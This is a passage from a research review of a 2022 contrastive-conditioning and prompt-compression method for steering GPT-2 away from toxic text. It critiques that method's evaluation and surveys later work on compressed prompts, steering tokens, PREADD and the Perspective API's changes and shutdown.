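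The toxic context fills most of GPT-2's input window, so the researchers wanted to compress it. The remaining space is enough for the tests, where an average opening and a full continuation total about 32 tokens, but not for a page of text. The long context also adds computation to one of the three model runs needed for each token. Even with short contexts, three runs of the full model would take roughly three times as much computation as one. Wingate and colleagues call the method computationally efficient but report no timings. For comparison, Krause and colleagues guided GPT-2 XL with a model less than a quarter of its size, which increased the time per token by about 58%.

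### Toxicity with the full contexts

Wingate and colleagues tested the method on all four GPT-2 models with 2,000 random openings from RealToxicityPrompts, generating the standard 25 continuations per opening. They describe the sample as balanced between toxic and non-toxic openings, but only about 22% of the openings in the dataset are toxic, so a random sample should have about 440 toxic ones. They may have been thinking of the dataset's four equal score ranges, which apply to the full sentences the openings come from.

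Wingate and his coauthors plot the toxicity results but give no table of scores, and their text describes only the trends. Toxicity fell as ω increased in all four models, though the effect was weaker in larger ones. They describe the results at the highest ω as "competitive" with PPLM, which they call the best decoding method at the time.

Wingate and colleagues consider this last result consistent with earlier work by Liu and colleagues. But that study varied the size of the experts and used GPT-2 Large as the steered model in its main test. In contrastive conditioning, the same model is both the guide and the model being steered, so a larger one could do worse because it is harder to steer or because it is a poorer guide. Wingate and colleagues' experiments with pairs of models, described below, point at least partly to the second explanation.

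### Compressed contexts and the single token

The researchers then compressed both contexts to various lengths, down to one vector each, and repeated the tests. Nearly all the compressed versions reduced toxicity at least as much as the full text, and a single vector often reduced it most.

Stronger steering alone could produce that result, since any method can lower toxicity further by sacrificing more fluency. To check, the researchers plotted expected maximum toxicity against perplexity for a range of ω values. They used 3,000 continuations per setting and computed perplexity with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. Lower toxicity generally came with higher perplexity. At the same perplexity, though, the compressed contexts were generally less toxic than the full ones, and contexts of one, two or four vectors were often the least toxic. This is the best evidence in the paper that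 compression improves the steering rather than just strengthening it.

Wingate and colleagues write that the result "is not well understood". They hypothesize that the smallest compressed prompts retain only the essential attribute, toxicity. This fits their method of training the vectors, which favours features that slightly change many predictions, such as tone. It would also explain why longer compressed prompts often steer less well, even though they imitate the original text more faithfully. If the details of the toxic context add noise to the comparison, a less faithful copy could steer better. The researchers don't test this directly, for instance by checking which words gain or lose probability under each version. The result also rests on one pair of contexts.

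Perplexity is also an incomplete check on quality because it can miss repetition. In an ablation, Lu and colleagues trained Quark only on its least toxic outputs, and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115. Perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, still below the 32.4 they list for DExperts, but the text became very repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs dropping from 0.79 to 0.43. Wingate and colleagues don't measure diversity or relevance to the opening, and they report no human ratings of toxicity, whereas the GeDi, DExperts, self-debiasing and Quark studies all used human raters.

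With the full contexts, contrastive conditioning needs no fine-tuning and no backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients through a network, and Wingate and colleagues promote it on those grounds. Compression removes part of this advantage because it takes hours of backpropagation through the whole model. By comparison, Liu and colleagues needed only about three minutes on one processor to fine-tune experts that did about as well as GeDi. The compressed contexts still require no labeled comments or extra stored models.

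### Small models steering large ones

The formula allows p⁺ and p⁻ to come from a different model than the one that supplies p. Wingate and colleagues used each of the four GPT-2 models to steer itself and the other three, with ω = 10. Toxicity always fell most when the smallest model did the steering, both with the full contexts and with contexts of 64 vectors. An operator could therefore reduce toxicity in a large model with two extra runs of a small one, which would take little computation.

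The result is surprising because the smallest GPT-2, which seems to be the best at steering away from toxic text, is the worst at recognizing it. Schick and colleagues had found that larger models recognize toxic text better and that the smallest GPT-2 does no better than chance. When they asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models again did no better than chance.

Schick and colleagues, however, required a model to answer a question about a text, whereas contrastive conditioning only requires insults to become more likely after a page of insults than after a page of kind sentences. A model can do that by repeating the vocabulary it has just read, and a small model might even follow such surface patterns more strongly than a large one. Size gave no advantage in another test, in which Schick and colleagues applied self-debiasing to two versions of BERT, an older language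 model, and measured social stereotypes. Bias fell by 3.7 percentage points in the smaller version and 3.3 in the larger.

The experiment with pairs of models has a more basic weakness, which is that it fixes ω at 10 and reports only toxicity. If the smallest model's two distributions differ from each other more than the larger models' do, the same ω produces a stronger push, which would lower toxicity and probably also fluency. The results for DExperts show some sign of this trade-off. Its small experts had slightly lower expected maximum toxicity than its large ones (0.302 against 0.314) but were clearly worse on fluency, with a perplexity of 38.2 against 32.4. A fair test of contrastive conditioning would compare guides of different sizes at equal perplexity, as Wingate and colleagues did for compressed and full contexts. Without that comparison, their experiment shows that small models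 can steer large ones, but not that they steer better than larger guides do.

### Is the method state of the art?

Wingate and colleagues say their method provides state-of-the-art toxicity reduction among decode-time methods. Their only stated comparison is with PPLM, but Liu and colleagues had already published much lower toxicity scores for GeDi (0.363) and DExperts (0.314) than for PPLM (0.520). Wingate and colleagues cite both GeDi and DExperts but report no tests of either on their own 2,000 openings.

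They probably relied on the more favourable scores that Gehman and colleagues had reported for PPLM, which others also used. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), which proposes a different way to reduce toxicity, reprints them as 0.32 on non-toxic openings and 0.52 on toxic ones. The average would be about 0.36 in a sample with 22% toxic openings and 0.42 in an evenly split one. Being competitive with PPLM could therefore mean a score around 0.4, or higher by Liu and colleagues' measurements.

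That doesn't show that contrastive conditioning is worse than GeDi or DExperts. Toxic openings raise the scores, and Liu and colleagues' set has none, so comparing the published numbers puts Wingate and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. The choice of openings can also change how the methods rank. When Lu and colleagues used prompts for creative writing, GeDi scored 0.261 and DExperts 0.343, the reverse of their usual ranking. The Perspective API's scoring also changed over time, which makes comparisons between papers even less reliable.

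The claim is easier to defend if it covers only methods that need no labelled data and no additional trained model, which excludes GeDi, DExperts and PPLM. The closest comparison would then be self-debiasing, which also steers a model using only text. Wingate and colleagues don't mention it, and the published results can't be used to rank the two methods, because Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on especially difficult prompts and reported the share of toxic continuations.

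### Limitations and misuse

The method does not eliminate toxicity, so Wingate and colleagues advise against deploying it in any system that can't tolerate toxic output at all. They also expect it to be less effective against subtler problems such as mild sexism or microaggressions, at least without more carefully written contexts. This may be because the formula scores one token at a time against a page of overt abuse, and a prejudiced sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words.

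They recommend methods such as Quark, which reduce toxicity more, wherever an operator can change the model's weights and doesn't need to adjust or combine several kinds of steering later. Shoeybi had also worked on changing the weights. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping, Shoeybi and colleagues (2022) found that further training on text that a model had generated itself consistently beat existing baselines at various model sizes.

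Swapping the two contexts makes the method increase toxicity, because it turns each classifier score c into 1 − c. In the worked example, at ω = 1, the insult's probability would then rise from 69% to 90% instead of falling to 34%. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could easily use the method this way, but they see little additional risk because existing methods can do the same. That seems reasonable, since putting the toxic context in front of a model would already make its output more toxic. They left the toxic context out of the paper to avoid printing gratuitously offensive text, but posted it in a public code repository so that others could replicate the work.

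## Later work on compressed prompts, contrasting prompts and toxicity scores, 2023 to 2026

Later researchers in prompt compression mainly objected that the 2022 method needs a separate training run for every new prompt. Li, Su and Collier (2024), in *500xCompressor*, write that it therefore lacks generality, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Former*, object to how much computation it requires. Each run takes hours, so the method suits a prompt that an operator will reuse many times, but not a document that someone asks about once.

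### One model that compresses any instruction

Mu and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by training a model to compress prompts itself. They add a new "gist" token to the model's vocabulary and place one or more copies of it between an instruction and the input it applies to. They then change the attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens each token can use, so that tokens after the gist tokens cannot use the instruction directly. If the instruction is to translate a sentence into French, for example, that request can reach the later tokens only through the gist tokens. The mask change takes about ten lines of code. Training is otherwise ordinary instruction fine-tuning, on about 130,000 examples covering 105,000 tasks.

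Once trained, the model compresses a new instruction just by reading it. An operator can then store the pair of vectors (a key and a value) that each layer of the network computed at the gist token. By contrast, each soft token in the 2022 work is a single vector at the input.

Mu and colleagues, who cite the 2022 method as a form of context distillation, present their own as the same idea averaged over many tasks:

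min over G of E[ KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_G(y | G(t), x) ) ]

Here t is an instruction, x is an input, y is the answer, and G(t) is the compressed instruction. Wingate and colleagues search for the vectors that compress a single fixed t, whereas gisting learns a function G that predicts such vectors for any t.

A single gist token worked about as well as several. Mu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare answers generated from gist tokens with those of a similarly trained model given the full instruction, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. On new human-written instructions, the compressed version won 45.8% of comparisons with LLaMA-7B and 42.5% with the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. Models given no instruction won only 22.2% and 29.6%. When human raters judged 100 of the examples, the compressed versions won 52.3% and 40.6%.

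The headline figure of 26-fold compression comes from these instructions, which average about 26 tokens and shrink to one. Compressing them is much easier than compressing the 900-token toxic context of 2022, and it reduced running time by at most 4.2%. Li and colleagues later compressed passages of up to 480 tokens into as few as one, without changing the model that reads the result. The model kept 62% to 73% of the question-answering score it had with the full text.

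### Cartridges: a separate training run for each text

A separate training run can still be worthwhile for a text that many people ask about, such as a company's annual report or a large body of code. A model working with a long text stores keys and values for every token in memory, in the KV cache. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) freeze the model and train a much smaller cache for each text. This cache, called a cartridge, has keys and values at every layer for a chosen number of positions, from 128 to 8,192 in their main scaling tests.

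They first trained cartridges to predict the text itself. The model could then recite the text almost perfectly using 107 times less memory, but it did poorly on other kinds of questions. Dong and colleagues ran into a similar problem with tokens trained only to reconstruct a prompt.

In the version that worked, the model produces its own training data. A program shows it a chunk of the text, 512 to 4,096 tokens long, with a general request, for instance to summarize the chunk or ask a question about it. The model then writes both sides of a short conversation. Training adjusts the cartridge Z to minimise

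Σ KL( p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_Z(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where c is the chunk, x the conversation, and the sum runs over all positions in all conversations. The loss has the same form as the one that Wingate and colleagues used, but they computed theirs on unrelated web text. In a conversation about the document, a single fact can determine the next word, so the cartridge has to store it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that cartridges matched the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at its peak. They also tested a Llama model that can read only 128,000 tokens at once, giving it a cartridge made from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The model translated better with the cartridge than with as much of the book as it could read, and about as well as with a 60,000-token selection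 made by hand.

This supports the view that the 2022 vectors lost details because of the text used to train them, but a cartridge also has far more capacity than a few input vectors, which may explain some of the difference. Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, so each text still requires substantial computation.

Cartridges can also be combined without further training. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges made from the annual reports of four companies. On questions that required both reports, the joined pair predicted the correct answers better than one cartridge alone or the original text cut to fit the model's input limit. The researchers could not compare the pair with the full text of both reports because it exceeds that limit.

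### Steering tokens and the learned "and"

Compressed instructions about how to write are harder to combine. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, compress an instruction such as "Answer in French" into a single input vector, which they call a steering token. One copy of a frozen model reads a question followed by the instruction, and another reads the question followed by the steering token. Training changes only the token, to minimise

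KL( p(y | question, instruction) ‖ p(y | question, token) )

over the words of the answer y. This is nearly the 2022 objective again, but the training text consists of answers that follow the instruction. Radevski and colleagues use 50,000 questions per behaviour and ten paraphrases of each instruction, so that the token doesn't depend on one wording. They also flatten both probability distributions before comparing them, which makes the token match the model's less likely choices as well as its favourite.

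In a second stage, they train one more vector, the "and" token, which goes between two steering tokens. The first copy of the model receives the question with both instructions, and the second receives the question, one steering token, the "and" token and the other steering token. Training changes only the "and" token and leaves the steering tokens fixed, so the "and" token has to learn how to combine behaviours in general instead of adjusting particular ones. An extra penalty grows when it points in a similar direction to any steering token, which discourages it from becoming a copy of one.

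They tested 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering the language, length, letter case and number of sentences of an answer. They trained the "and" token on pairs drawn from 11 of these and held out the other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and exactly three sentences). An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every requested behaviour. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. "New" combinations contain at least one of the four held-out behaviours.

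| What the model receives | Two behaviours, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Trained "and" plus plain instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

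Without the trained "and" token, the other tokens interfere with each other and their order matters a lot. Swapping two of them changed accuracy by 25.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.3 when the trained token was between them. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, removing the "and" token reduced accuracy on new pairs from 69.1% to 49.7%.

These results are much stronger evidence of interference than the 2022 composition test, in which one compressed prompt also seemed to crowd out the other. The improvement from the "and" token supports the idea that some of this interference arises because the vectors are trained separately.

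The tokens' advantage over plain instructions depends on the model. Radevski and colleagues compared seven models from five families. On new pairs, the tokens beat instructions by more than one point in only two, Qwen3-8B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and in Gemma3-4B the tokens did 2.5 points worse. Using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone in all seven models, by 0.3 to 9.6 points on new pairs, but this saves no space because the instructions are still in the input.

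The objection to the 2022 method still applies. Even the "new" behaviours had their own steering tokens, each trained on 50,000 questions, so only the way of combining tokens carries over without further training. The study doesn't cover qualities such as tone or toxicity, which are harder for a program to check than word counts.

### PREADD: steering with one toxic sentence

For contrasting prompts, the closest later method is one by Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*. They cite self-debiasing but not the 2022 paper, so the resemblance to contrastive conditioning is not evidence of influence. PREADD runs the model on the text so far, h, and again with a prefix r in front. The new distribution is

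p̃(x) ∝ p(x | r, h)^α · p(x | h)^(1−α)

With α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the prefix's effect. Negative values push the model away from the prefix. At α = −1, the setting for reducing toxicity, the formula becomes p(x | h)² / p(x | r, h). If the prefix raises a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.08, its weight falls to 0.005, a quarter of the original value. If the prefix halves a word's probability, its weight doubles.

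PREADD replaces the polite context with the plain model, so it runs the model twice per token instead of the three times that contrastive conditioning needs. Its prefix is also much shorter than the 2022 toxic context. It is one sentence stating that the following text contains stereotypes, threats, sexually explicit material or profanity.

Pei and colleagues tested the method on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, with the 1,000 most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts. Average toxicity fell from 0.375 to 0.299. FUDGE, a classifier-based method, lowered it only to 0.355, although its classifier was trained on the dataset's own toxicity labels. Rewording the prefix to say that the text is *not* toxic raised the average to 0.441. That supports the argument by Schick and colleagues that negated descriptions backfire, at least in models that, like OPT-6.7B, were not trained to follow instructions.

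One variant uses a toxic sentence as the prefix, chosen from a bank of 1,000 for its similarity to the opening. This did slightly better than the fixed description on random openings (0.122 against 0.134) but worse on the most toxic ones (0.326 against 0.299). Examples of abuse, which Wingate and colleagues used, are therefore not clearly better or worse than a description of it.

Unlike Wingate and colleagues, Pei and colleagues also used human raters, who judged 400 continuations of toxic openings from each version of the model. The raters judged 56.0% of the continuations toxic without steering and 43.8% with it. The share they considered fluent fell from 61.5% to 56.5%. With α above 2.5 or below −2.5, the text tends to become incoherent because nonsensical words gain too much weight. Pei and colleagues recommend discarding unlikely words before steering, as DExperts does.

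### Two detoxification methods from 2026

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reduce toxicity by adjusting each prompt's input vectors separately. Their program generates a continuation and scores it with the Perspective API. It then adds small random changes to the vectors, scores the resulting continuations, and moves the vectors in the direction that seems to lower the score. It stops once the score falls below 0.5, usually after three or four rounds. The changes are so small that the vectors still decode to the original words.

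Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 difficult openings, with three continuations each. The highest toxicity score for each opening fell on average from 0.591 to 0.156, and the share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. Perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the program searches for text that the same scorer will rate below the threshold. To check the results, they also graded them with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and again found lower toxicity than with other methods at similar perplexity.

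Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, clean up a model's training text. A language model rewrites toxic passages while a smaller model, trained on toxic text, runs alongside it. The method reduces the probability of words to which the smaller model gives a higher probability than the main model does. As in DExperts, the contrast is between two models rather than two contexts.

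After further training on the rewritten text, GPT-2 XL's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for the kinds of abuse the rewriting covered, and from 0.41 to 0.22 for other kinds. Much of the reduction came from the contrast. In a simpler version of the procedure, Shao and colleagues measured 0.48 when the model rewrote passages from instructions alone and 0.27 when they added the contrast.

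However, the trained model's text became more repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.43 to 0.22, and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5. The toxicity scores came from Detoxify, which had also helped select the rewritten passages.

### What changed in the Perspective API

Saglam and Kalogerias reran every earlier method in their comparison because the Perspective API's scores change over time. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues had used the API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of openings labelled toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

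The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford researchers, had published toxicity results for 37 language models over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, the share of toxic text changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity for a detoxification method published only months earlier fell from 0.332 to 0.236.

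Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving its versions numbers that researchers could cite. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service and criticize researchers for relying on a tool they didn't control. They also object that researchers often used it both to label and filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so its mistakes could pass unnoticed. This applies more to Quark, which trained on Perspective's scores, than to contrastive conditioning, whose contexts people wrote by hand. Their criticism that Perspective tends to miss implicit hate speech affects both methods, because a low score doesn't rule out the subtler prejudice that Wingate and colleagues expected contrastive conditioning to handle badly.

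The unstable scores most weaken the 2022 paper's comparisons with other work, including its claims to compete with PPLM and to be state of the art. Gehman and colleagues had scored PPLM's output by September 2020, about two years before the 2022 paper appeared. If the service became more lenient in between, the newer method would look better for that reason alone. Nobody can tell how much of the change had happened by 2022, because Pozzobon and colleagues compared only the original scores and those from February 2023.

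Comparisons within the paper, such as those between compressed and full contexts, weak and strong steering, or small and large models, are more reliable. If the same version of Perspective scored both sides, a general shift toward lower scores would change the numbers but probably not the direction of the differences. Small differences are less certain, since retraining can affect some kinds of text more than others. Changes to Perspective don't affect the perplexities, which came from GPT-J, or the tests of what a compressed prompt retains, which didn't use Perspective.

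The labels on the openings are also out of date. Wingate and colleagues used a random sample of 2,000 openings. By the 2023 scores, a sample like that would contain about 235 toxic openings instead of 440. Studies that report results separately for toxic and non-toxic openings would now classify many openings differently.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to use it to score new continuations after the closure. To repeat the 2022 toxicity experiments, researchers will need to run a different classifier on the output of every method they compare. Detoxify is one candidate, but it was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data and therefore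 inherits much of the same definition of toxicity.
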